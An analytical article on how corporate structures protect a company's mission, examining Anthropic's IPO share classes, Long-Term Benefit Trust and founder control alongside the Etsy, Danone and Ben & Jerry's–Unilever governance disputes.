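|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | The founders' company | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of four directors |
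| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" |

The employees' Class E shares are the most unusual. Anthropic stated in its registration statement that they carry no economic rights, so their only function is voting. Rijo reported that employees who join a competitor lose them. The fate of the trust appears to be one of the limited matters on which employees can vote with these shares, since Mowshowitz read the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker also reported that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

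If Mowshowitz is right, the override now serves a different purpose from the 2023 version, which protected investors from the trustees. Investors who bought shares in the listing cannot use the new one without the founders and employees. A hedge fund that wants faster product releases, for example, would first have to persuade both groups. In its filing, the company warned holders of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes.

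The trustees are therefore well protected from investors but less protected from management. If they tried to restrain Dario Amodei, he and his co-founders would already control one of the two groups needed to overrule them, so the employees would decide whether the trust survived.

Employees might not side with the trustees. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board gave way (Fortune, 2026). Employees may admire the executive whom the trustees want to restrain. They may also own ordinary shares that would lose value if the company stopped selling a product, even though their Class E shares pay nothing. Managers decide whom to hire and dismiss, so over several years they can change who has a vote. Employees who feel strongly enough about safety to resign and join a rival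 also lose their votes.

On the other hand, some people joined Anthropic because of its safety commitments. It took Karnofsky about a year of internal argument to change the company's scaling policy, even though the change needed no employee vote. If employees could formally refuse, executives would have to explain to several thousand well-informed people why the trust should lose its power. That would be much harder to do quietly than amending a private company's certificate.

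The company has also made provisions for the trust's special stock to disappear. According to the filing, quoted by KSL, these "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the rules on its public benefit purpose. But those rules mostly permit directors to give up profit, and without the trust, stockholders would elect all the directors who decide whether to do so.

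### Whether an override protects the mission

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that Anthropic's trust might be powerless. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and Anthropic had not published the details. He thought the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A trust meant to restrain stockholders adds little to an ordinary board if it can act only with their approval.

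The strongest part of this criticism concerned secrecy. Outsiders could not tell whether an override took 85% of widely scattered votes, which would make it unlikely, or only the agreement of three large investors, which would leave the trust with almost no power. Publishing the agreements met that complaint. Giving the founders a majority of the general vote also made it much less likely that outside investors could capture the company. But Stein-Perlman's question can still be asked about the founders and employees: can the trust do anything that they jointly oppose?

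Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, were more worried about trustees with too much power. They studied "mission guardians", their term for people who can override investors for a mission and who choose their own successors. A company can reward managers for raising profits, but "benefiting humanity" is too open-ended to reward that way. Guardians therefore have neither investors who can replace them nor incentives that keep them working toward the mission. The usual criticism is that guardians will do too little because the company always needs money. Fried and Reiter argued that they may also do too much and hurt both investors and their own mission.

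Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it let a self-perpetuating group of directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the license of the company's Israeli licensee. Several American states sold Unilever securities in response, and the dispute led to years of litigation. Unilever then gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel indefinitely, so the directors had brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried, who has served as an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper, told Fortune that these directors "couldn't easily be removed". Fried and Reiter interpreted the failed dismissal of Altman in a similar way, since it nearly destroyed OpenAI and many of its most safety-minded researchers then left.

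They thought a "kill switch" like Anthropic's could reduce this risk, and might explain why Anthropic had avoided a similar crisis. They also acknowledged that such an override makes guardians less able to serve the mission as well as less able to harm investors, so guardians are more likely to do too little. They did not claim to know whether society would be better off if investors could never remove OpenAI's guardians.

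Their evidence supports only a limited conclusion. They found just three companies with guardians of this kind, and one of the two failures came after the guardians and Unilever had settled their conflicts privately for about two decades. It is also unclear whether a formal override would have saved the mission in either case. Both sets of guardians lost anyway, one to a parent company that got around them and the other to a staff revolt. The cases do suggest that people with enough money or bargaining power will override guardians whether or not the documents let them, in which case an orderly vote might do less damage than a week of resignations and threats.

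An override works equally well against good and bad trustees. Suppose the trustees delay a product for six months, which costs investors $50 billion. In one case the delay prevents a disaster that would have cost the public $200 billion, and in the other it prevents nothing. Investors who care only about their returns have the same reason to remove the trustees in both cases, because they lose the same amount either way. Only voters who also care about the public have a reason to treat the two cases differently.

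A high threshold for removing the trustees helps if some voters would give up money for the mission. Suppose these voters hold 20% of the votes and everyone else votes for profit. At a 75% threshold, the profit-seekers can remove the trustees alone. At 85%, they need a quarter of the mission-minded voters to agree that the trustees have gone wrong, so the result depends partly on whether the trustees are still serving the mission, and not only on what investors want. If the mission-minded voters later sell half their shares to people who care only about profit, the 85% threshold no longer offers any protection, because the profit-seekers then hold 90%.

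A company could also give large holdings less weight, for example by giving each shareholder votes equal to the square root of their number of shares. An investor with 1 million shares would then have 1,000 votes, as many as 100 employees with 100 shares each. The investor could get around the rule by dividing the shares equally among 100 accounts, which would raise its total to 10,000 votes. Anthropic's separate class for employees avoids this problem because an investor cannot join it by buying shares.

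Fried and Reiter also doubted that guardians at one or two companies would achieve much, because rivals without guardians would take the opportunities the guarded companies gave up. Anthropic made the same objection to pausing alone. The objection is weaker for dangers that each company creates separately.

The trust may have influence even if it never wins an open dispute. A chief executive who knows that the trustees can replace four directors may drop a plan before anyone objects to it. The threat of an override can likewise restrain the trustees without a vote, as it does Lohmann's central banker. If an override would cost those who use it $10 billion in lost customers and departing staff, they will accept a delay that costs them $8 billion but not one that costs $30 billion. Trustees who understand this can safely insist on the $8 billion delay but would have to shorten the $30 billion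 one.

If there are no public disputes between Anthropic's trustees and executives, it is hard to know why. The two groups may agree, the executives may be anticipating the trustees' objections, or the trustees may have stopped objecting. Anthropic could help outsiders tell which is true by publishing how often the trustees objected to a decision, whether they asked for an outside review, and what the company did next.

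## What happens when founders lose control or leave

Anthropic's founders elect three of its seven directors, and together with the employees they can apparently overrule its trustees. Many mission-driven companies rely on their founders in this way, so the mission can depend on how long the founders stay and whether they keep their votes and still believe in it.

### Why missions depend on founders

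Founders usually wrote the promise, and some employees joined because they trusted the founders to keep it. Much of what a mission-driven company does is also not required by any document. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen not to develop image and video generation models, which could have sold well, because it wanted the computing power for research and safety. A new chief executive could reverse that choice without breaking a promise or amending a policy.

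Founders most often lose control gradually, through dilution. Suppose they own all of a company with one vote per share, and in each funding round the company issues investors new shares that make up 20% of the new total. The founders own 80% after one round, 51% after three and 41% after four. The investors can then outvote them, even though the founders have sold none of their shares. A board can also dismiss a founder from management, and founders may resign, fall out with each other or die.

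Special voting shares protect founders' control against dilution. If their shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, founders keep a majority of the votes until they own less than about 9% of the company. But these shares may expire under a sunset rule, and the founders can then lose their majority at once.

### Sunsets and the evidence on them

A date-based sunset ends the founders' special votes after a fixed period. Groupon's founders, for example, lost theirs in 2016, five years after the company listed. Investors know in advance when control will pass to them, but the date has nothing to do with the mission, so a safety company's founders could lose control in the year its products become most dangerous.

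An ownership-based sunset ends the founders' extra votes when their stake falls below a set fraction, such as 10%. This keeps control with people who would share in any losses. But it penalizes founders who give their shares to charity, and founders who want to sell can ask the company for different terms. Law360's *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan* describes a Delaware lawsuit over a plan that would let Cloudflare's co-founders sell billions of dollars of stock and keep voting control. The company argued that the plan was a fair way to keep its longtime leaders engaged.

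An event-based sunset ends a founder's extra voting power when, for example, the founder dies or leaves the company. This suits a mission that rests on one person's judgment, but it also gives anyone who wants that voting power to end a reason to push the founder out.

Special shares have become common. Lichtenberg cited figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class had trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may have helped, but founders of the most promising companies can also demand better terms, so some of these companies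 would probably have done well without it.

Studies over longer periods are less favorable to dual-class shares. The economists Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that American companies with dual-class shares were worth more than similar companies when they listed, but that this advantage disappeared within six to nine years. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in 2018 that seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent dual-class shares traded at a significant discount to those whose dual-class shares had a sunset. That year the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds, asked the stock exchanges to require sunsets within seven years.

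All these figures measure what investors earned. A founder who gives up revenue for safety could lower a company's value while using the special shares as intended, so the evidence supports sunsets more strongly for ordinary companies than for mission-driven ones. But it does suggest that a founder's judgment becomes less valuable to a company over time, and that might be true of judgment about safety as well.

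### One share with 50.1% of the votes

*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic was preparing extra votes to help insulate its founders from outside shareholders. The result was Class F, a single share with no claim on profits, which belongs to a company called Founder LLC. The members of Founder LLC are seven Anthropic founders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reported that the filing excludes Mann, who has been at Anthropic since its founding and whom the company still calls a co-founder.

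The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, so its number of votes changes with the number of other shares. If the public and other Class A holders have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issues another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share has about 12.05 billion. Selling more stock therefore does not reduce the founders' majority, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out.

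Ordinary ten-vote shares would not have kept the founders in control, because they have pledged 80% of their equity to charitable causes. That would reduce their combined stake from about 10% of the company to 2%, which at ten votes a share would give them about 17% of the votes. According to Lichtenberg, a founder can keep a say over the Class F share after giving away 98% of their stock. Each founder who did so would have about 4.8 million shares left, worth roughly $400 million at the offer price of $83. If all seven did so, they would together own about 0.2% of the company and still control most of the general vote.

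A majority of the seven members decides how the share votes, and *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) noted that any four can therefore control it. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. Ya Libnan reported that a founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". Dismissal without cause is not on that list, so a chief executive whom the board dismissed over a disagreement might still help decide how the share votes.

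The share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. It has no fixed expiry date. If each founder independently had a 5% chance of leaving in any year and nobody replaced them, the chance that fewer than three remained would be about 10% after ten years and 51% after twenty. The founders could easily keep control for much longer than the seven years that institutional investors recommend.

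Dina reported that the founders may name successors, ranked in order and kept confidential. Reuters counted these successors toward the minimum of three when it described the September draft, while Lichtenberg's account of the October filing mentions only the seven founders. If successors count, the share might outlast every person who made Anthropic's original promises and pass to people outsiders can't identify in advance.

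Zinner used the final prospectus to confirm the 50.1% figure and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to elect four directors. The rules described here on deadlock, lapse and successors come from the earlier filings.

### Three scenarios

According to loops, holders of preferred stock had their own board seat before the listing. The general vote now fills that seat and the two held by Dario and Daniela Amodei. Who elects these three directors depends on the state of the Class F share.

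| What happens | Class F share | Three general directors | Four trust directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One founder leaves and has no successor | Continues, and four of six must agree | Founders | Trust |
| The founders split four to three | Votes as the four decide | The four founders | Trust |
| The founders split and no majority agrees | Follows the Class A vote | Class A holders | Trust |
| Five leave, and no successors count | Lapses after 90 days | Class A holders | Trust |
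| Five leave, and successors who count replace them | Continues | Founders and successors | Trust |

If one of the seven founders leaves, the remaining six still outvote everyone else, but they can now tie three to three, which seven could do only if someone abstained. Further departures let fewer people control the founders' share of the vote. Three can direct it when five founders remain, and two can when three remain.

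If the founders split four to three, the four could still elect all three directors, and the other three would have only their Class A votes. But if one of the four abstained, neither side would have a majority of the seven, and the Class A holders would decide. If 60% of them backed a candidate, 60% of the Class F votes would go the same way and the candidate would win. Three founders who expected investors to agree with them would therefore need only one of the other four to abstain. A quarrel among the founders could also give investors more influence, although investors could not vote the founders out.

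If five founders left and no successors counted, the other two would presumably have to agree on how to vote the share until it lapsed. After that, Class A holders would elect three directors. Departed founders could vote their own Class A shares like any other holder. Amazon's and Google's stakes could also become more important, because Anthropic stated that their nonvoting Class N shares generally convert to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A buyer who acquired both stakes would have at least 28% of the Class A votes.

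Even so, that buyer could not elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz wrote that the trust would run Anthropic once enough founders had left. That may overstate the trustees' power, since they have no authority over daily management or strategy, but nobody else would elect as many directors. Their security would depend on whose consent the override required. If it still required the founders' consent, it might be impossible to use. If the employees could act alone, or the investors took the founders' place, the trustees could be easier to remove than before.

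### When the leader falls: Etsy and Danone

Anthropic's sunset provision is untested. Etsy and Danone both lost leaders who were closely identified with a mission, though neither leader was a founder or had special voting rights.

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012. B Lab, a nonprofit, awards this certification to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. It is separate from the legal status of a public benefit corporation (PBC). Etsy listed in 2015, and its shares soon fell well below their first-day price. In May 2017 a hedge fund with about 2% of the stock publicly demanded changes, and the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with one of its own members, Josh Silverman. Within two months Etsy had announced it would cut more than a fifth of its staff.

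B Lab required Etsy to become a PBC to keep its certification. At the time, converting would have required the votes of two thirds of the shares, many of them held by investors who had just seen the company change direction. In November Etsy announced that it would not convert, and it gave up the certification. Silverman did not need a shareholder vote to do this.

Etsy's record on the rest of its mission was mixed. In 2018 it raised the fee on each sale from 3.5% to 5%, which was hard to reconcile with its aim of helping small sellers, though it also brought them many more buyers. In 2019 it began to offset all the carbon emissions from its shipping. Investors did not object to a social program that the company could afford, but Etsy dropped the certification, which would have restricted future managers.

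In June 2020, more than 99% of the votes cast by shareholders of Danone, the French food company, supported making it an *entreprise à mission*, a status that France had created a year earlier. A company with this status writes a purpose and social and environmental goals into its articles of association. A committee that includes at least one employee monitors its progress, and an independent body checks the results. Danone's chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, told shareholders that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits.

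Danone's board removed Faber in March 2021, less than nine months after the vote. The company's shares had lagged those of its rivals, and two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, had pressed for new leadership. Danone kept the legal status. Its investors had mainly complained about returns and management, and shareholders would have needed a two-thirds majority to delete the mission from the articles.

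In both cases, the easier course was to do nothing. Etsy's leaders had to arrange a difficult vote to keep its certification, while Danone would keep its status unless somebody arranged a vote to remove it. A company that expects its leaders to change should therefore prefer a commitment that lasts until somebody acts to end it over one that its managers must keep renewing.

But keeping the legal status requires little of a company. Even under Faber, the status did not stop Danone from announcing up to 2,000 job cuts a few months after the vote. If managers neglect the goals, a French court can order the company to stop describing itself as mission-driven, which is a mild penalty for a company of Danone's size. The status's survival is good evidence that a mission clause can outlast the person who promoted it, but much weaker evidence that the clause changes what their successor does.

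### Founder control as a mission lock

If Faber had controlled 50.1% of Danone's votes, Bluebell and Artisan would have had little chance of removing him. This is the main argument for founder control. A founder who expects to stay can accept several years of lower profits, and employees and customers know whom they are relying on. In its prospectus, Anthropic described its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

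Safeguards that only keep investors out don't protect a company's commitments if the founders change their minds. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause in February 2026 without any outside investor forcing it to. Votes that protect leaders from investors would have protected that decision as well as the refusal to drop the two military restrictions. Founder control by itself made neither choice more likely. It means the company will do whatever the founders think is right, so outsiders have to judge the founders.

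The founders also have a financial interest, since each one's shares were worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. Their pledge to give away 80% would still leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge may also weaken their interest in the share price less than it appears to, because a founder who cares about a charity wants the donation to be worth more.

Investors sometimes want more caution than founders do. Reuters contrasted Anthropic with Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its votes. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg's control blocked investors who were asking for more protection of the public. A mission lock that depends on the founders can fail this way whenever they are less careful than their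 shareholders.

At Anthropic, the trust provides some protection against this because it elects more directors than the founders do. Having both founder control and the trust helps most when only one of them fails. It helps little if both are wrong, or if the founders persuade employees to help remove the trustees.

### Should promises end when founders lose control?

A company could go further than ending voting rights and make its promises lapse when the founders lose control. Anthropic's Class F rule does not do this, because the company's certificate and contracts remain in force when the share lapses.

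There is a reasonable case for such a clause. Safety promises often depend on judgment, and founders cannot vouch for the judgment of successors they did not choose. They might promise more if their promises bound only them. The lapse would also be a warning to the public. Etsy's sellers and Danone's customers had to work out for themselves whether new management would keep the old promises. A company whose promises had publicly expired would have to make new ones or admit that it had none.

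Supporters can also claim that the clause deters takeovers. If customers and researchers stay because of the promises, a buyer who removes the founders will lose both groups and get a less valuable company.

The clause's effect depends on what the buyer wants. Suppose a buyer could earn an extra $30 billion by dropping a company's safety promises. Customers and staff worth $20 billion would leave, and breaking the promises while they were in force would cost another $15 billion in damages and litigation. Without the clause, the buyer would lose $5 billion by dropping the promises. With it, the promises are no longer in force, so the buyer gains $10 billion, and the clause attracts the buyer it was meant to deter. It also discourages a buyer who would gladly have kept the promises, because that buyer may lose the $20 billion anyway if customers don't believe new promises from a new owner.

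A lapse deters a takeover only if the buyer loses something it wants to keep. For example, when the founders lose control, customers could have the right to cancel their contracts, or a supplier could withdraw a license. Those terms make the company less attractive to a buyer but leave its duties to the public in place.

Founders could also trigger the exit themselves. If the trigger were the same as for the Class F share, five of them could resign from the LLC, wait 90 days and free the company from its promises while continuing to work there. The clause would also interfere with enforcement. Suppose trustees found that a chief executive was breaking a safety promise and wanted the board to dismiss him. If his departure counted as a loss of founder control, dismissing him would end the promise they were trying to enforce, and he could use that threat to keep his job.

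A PBC has less need for a deterrent because its board has some freedom to refuse a buyer. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) describes a July 2026 ruling that directors of a PBC do not have to get the highest possible price when control of the company changes hands. The court did not decide whether it might examine such deals more strictly in other ways. But the ruling can also help a new owner. In this case, two lenders had taken control of MPower Financing, a PBC, and the stockholders who sued over the deal lost.

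The objections are stronger than the case for the clause. Loss of founder control is a clear event, at least where a company defines it as precisely as Anthropic does, but it does not show whether the danger behind a promise has passed. It would be better for the same event to tighten the promise. A certificate could require two thirds of the votes, instead of a majority, to change the mission once the founders' share had lapsed. Then a buyer could not release the company from its promise by removing the founders, nor could the founders do so by leaving.

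## What happens when the company is sold

A buyer that acquires a whole company becomes its only stockholder and can pass almost any amendment alone, even while the founders are still there. Founders who want their mission to outlast a sale have to negotiate for that before they sign, and settle who will enforce the promise after they have been paid.

### What survives a merger

In a common form of merger, the buyer sets up a shell company, merges it into the target and pays the old stockholders in cash. Cohen's *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022) reproduces the contract under which Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in this way. When the merger took effect, new articles of incorporation replaced the old ones and the shell's bylaws became the company's bylaws, though both could be amended later.

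PBC status gives little protection after such a sale, because only stockholders can enforce it and the sole remaining stockholder has no reason to sue a company it owns. If it dislikes what the directors are doing, it can replace them.

That leaves the merger contract, but a buyer can make a sincere and detailed promise there that nobody is able to enforce. Only someone with standing, the right to bring a claim under the contract, can sue. The selling stockholders have their cash and no longer own any of the company. The company may have signed the contract, but the buyer now appoints the people who decide whether it sues. Employees, customers and charities did not sign, and merger contracts usually deny rights to outsiders. The Ben & Jerry's contract, for example, has a section headed "No Third-Party Beneficiaries".

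Doubt about whether anyone has standing to sue lowers the expected penalty for breaking a commitment. Suppose a buyer would gain $30 million by dropping a commitment and would owe $100 million if it lost in court. If someone certainly has standing and would win half the time, the expected penalty is $50 million, so the buyer is better off keeping the commitment. If there is only a 40% chance that the court will hear the claim, the expected penalty falls to $20 million, which is less than the buyer would gain by dropping the commitment.

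Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have some freedom to refuse a buyer who would drop the mission. Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026) describes the ruling on MPower Financing, a student lender, as the first to address how the usual duty to get the best price applies to PBC directors. Morrison Foerster noted that some lawyers call the directors' balancing duty a "sweet pill" because it may let a board turn down a higher offer.

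But MPower lost its independence to two of its lenders, not to a higher bidder. It was short of cash, and they offered roughly another $28 million. In return they received the right to appoint a majority of the board and to convert their debt into stock, which could cut everyone else's stake from 74.5% to 15%. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) reports that a special committee of directors approved the deal and that stockholders never voted on it. A company in that position has little bargaining power to ask for promises about its mission.

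### The bargain of 2000

Ben & Jerry's had more bargaining power. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded it in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through special voting shares after it went public. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value and buyers were interested. Unilever (2000) announced an offer of $43.60 a share, valuing the company at $326 million.

To win the deal, Unilever agreed to share power with a board that it could not appoint. Fried and Reiter set out the division from the governing documents:

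| Matter | Who had authority |
|---|---|
| Social mission | The independent board had "primary responsibility" |
| Brand integrity | The board could stop the chief executive from taking certain steps on products, marketing and trademarks |
| Board seats | The independent directors filled nine of eleven, and Unilever filled two |
| Chief executive | Unilever, after "good faith consultation" with a committee of the board |
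| Charitable giving | The board divided up the money, which Unilever had to provide for at least ten years |
| Finance, operations and anything else | Unilever |

Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to. The arrangement had no end date. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said its permanence set the deal apart and that "it isn't like Unilever can run out the clock".

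The last row of the table turned out to matter more than any clause about the mission. The board could object to decisions but had no staff to carry out its own, because everyone at Ben & Jerry's reported to a chief executive whom Unilever chose.

This worked tolerably well for about twenty years. The directors say they kept the recipes free of genetically modified ingredients and resisted cheaper ones. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. By the directors' account, Unilever kept it open after they objected. The two sides argued in private, and the directors sometimes considered suing.

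### The West Bank decision

Avi Zinger had held a license to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. In July 2020, Ben & Jerry's board told management to plan an end to the settlement sales, but the sales continued for another year. Unilever's shareholders later complained that nobody had told them about this resolution, and a judge ruled that Unilever had no duty to disclose it. The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott* reports that she ruled this way because Unilever still controlled whether the boycott would happen.

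On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added, against the board's wishes, that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that this was not its position. Fried and Reiter argue that the company could not have left the settlements without leaving Israel, because Israeli law forbids a seller to refuse customers based on where they live.

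At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, about thirty times what it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. But Unilever also published disappointing results that month, so the boycott explains only part of the fall.

Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring the Israeli business to him outright. He received permanent rights to the Hebrew names and the right to register Arabic ones, but not the English trademarks. The independent directors sued Unilever within days, arguing that the transfer took away their control of a brand they were supposed to safeguard. However, their written veto over trademarks applied to actions "by the CEO", and Unilever had made this transfer itself, so it could argue that the veto did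 not apply.

Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million in two installments to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later added $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or otherwise help the farmers who grow them. The independent directors were parties to this agreement but not to the one in 2000.

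The dispute resumed in less than two years. Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again. They accused Unilever of blocking donations, neglecting the almond payments and suppressing statements about the war in Gaza, and later of suppressing criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censoring anyone, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

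### How the owner emptied the board

The 2000 contract did not allow the owner to end the board's independence, but it left the owner in charge of the chief executive, the money and the company's routine legal administration. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief filed jointly with the former directors, alleges that Unilever and then Magnum used all of these against the board. The brief is one side's account, and no court has tested most of it.

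The directors say that in February 2024 a Unilever executive told Dave Stever, the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, to "fix your board" or lose his job. They also say his performance review faulted him for giving in to the board. Stever had worked at the company for more than thirty years when Unilever told the board in March 2025 that it intended to replace him. According to the directors, Unilever allowed four days for a response and announced the decision before the committee it was supposed to consult had been formed. Unilever says it tried to consult and that Stever resigned voluntarily. Even if the directors' account is accurate, the contract required only consultation, so Unilever could have replaced him lawfully by going more slowly.

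Money was the second source of pressure. Over 24 years, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation had received more than $68 million from Unilever without an audit. Unilever demanded one after the directors expanded their lawsuit, and it withheld most of a year's funding in the meantime. The directors say the audit found no wrongdoing, while Unilever said the foundation's trustees had resisted "basic oversight". In July 2026 the foundation warned that it might not be able to keep operating, and its parent company replied that it was "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). An owner may well have good reasons to audit a charity it funds, but a foundation that depends on its opponent for its budget is in a weak position to find out whether those reasons are good.

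In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a separate listed firm, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. According to the directors, Magnum had told investors that the spin-off would not change Ben & Jerry's special governance. Within days it amended the bylaws. Independent directors could now serve no more than nine years, including years already served, and had to sign Magnum's code of conduct. The time limit disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors left rather than sign the code, which they said would give Magnum access to their personal phones. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors were gone by late January and that the other two were both linked to the parent company and Unilever.

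The two sides disagreed about a few phrases in the contract:

| Words in the 2000 contract | The directors' reading | The owner's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The owner "shall not otherwise remove" a director unless a majority of the independent directors asks | A rule that disqualifies sitting directors removes them under another name | The company may lawfully amend its bylaws on who is eligible, and disqualification is not removal |
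| The board has "primary responsibility" for the mission and its members are "custodians" of the brand | They must be able to sue in the company's name to protect both | The role is limited, and the owner or its chief executive decides whether the company sues |
| The owner chooses the chief executive after "good faith consultation" | Unilever decided first and consulted afterwards | Unilever offered to consult and the directors would not engage |

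Magnum described its changes as "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. It also argued that the directors had waived their objection by accepting bylaw changes in 2022. The directors replied that the 2022 changes contained no term limits, and they cited an 1879 New York decision that a company cannot use its bylaws to take away a right secured by contract.

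The directors seem to have the better argument about the wording on removal. A ban on removing directors would offer little protection if the owner could write an eligibility rule to exclude the people it wanted gone. The owner's best point is that the contract already recognized a category of "Ineligible Director", so the parties expected some rules on who could serve. But the contract defined that term and set no limit on the total years a director could serve, and nobody had suggested one for 25 years.

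### The ruling of August 2026

benjerry1, in *The Rolling Cone*, a newsletter sympathetic to the directors, reported that they sought an emergency order only in April 2026, nearly four months after the bylaws changed, and that Judge P. Kevin Castel refused it because of the delay.

On August 21 Castel dismissed seven of the ten counts and part of an eighth, according to *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit* (Mishra, 2026). He recognized that the clauses giving the board authority were "in tension" with those limiting its members' power to sue. But the contract listed all the board's powers, and suing in the company's name was not among them, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*. He removed Ben & Jerry's itself as a plaintiff and made Magnum the main defendant in Unilever's place.

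The directors had warned that under this reading, the promises would depend on Unilever's willingness to sue itself. They also pointed out that the board had a veto over some of the chief executive's decisions. If only the owner or the chief executive could go to court for the company, the chief executive would have to sue himself to enforce that veto. These are good reasons to think the sellers meant the board to have a remedy, but they had not written one into the text, and Castel enforced the text as written. The censorship claims therefore failed without any finding on whether Unilever had censored the company.

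The claims that survived were narrower. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the directors may sue on their own behalf over the missed payments and challenge the new eligibility rules. The payments come from the 2022 settlement, which the directors signed themselves and which named amounts and recipients. A promise of $2.5 million to a charity has therefore held up better in court than the promise to preserve the company's social mission, although the sellers in 2000 would surely have said the mission mattered more.

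The owner acted before the case ended. On August 26, Ben & Jerry's said it had chosen three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation entirely. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). A company spokesperson said the appointments would give it "the right governance as per the merger agreement". If the former directors win, the court may have to decide which group is the real board.

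Magnum filed counterclaims on September 4. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum accused Mittal of abusive behavior and of channeling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers called the counterclaims intimidation and said Unilever executives had earlier dismissed such allegations as slander. Mittal is suing for defamation. By mid-September no court had decided whether the term limits broke the contract.

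### Whether the guardians or the owner defeated the mission

Fried and Reiter blame the independent directors. They call the outcome "double trouble" because it cost Unilever's investors money and gave Zinger permanent rights in place of a license that was about to expire. They also argue that the directors exceeded their mandate. The contract tied them to the company's "historical social mission", and its eleven listed priorities included sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to a growth hormone used in dairy cows. The company's articles called the mission "nonpartisan". As part of the 2000 deal, Ben & Jerry's had even agreed to help Unilever sell its ice cream in Israel.

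The directors describe a much broader history of activism. Before the sale, Ben & Jerry's had campaigned against Cold War military spending and spoken out on the Gulf War, so they consider a statement on the West Bank or Gaza consistent with the company's past. They also say that Unilever at first supported the 2021 decision, whereas Fried and Reiter say the board acted over Unilever's objections. The directors say the mission failed because Unilever and Magnum broke their promises.

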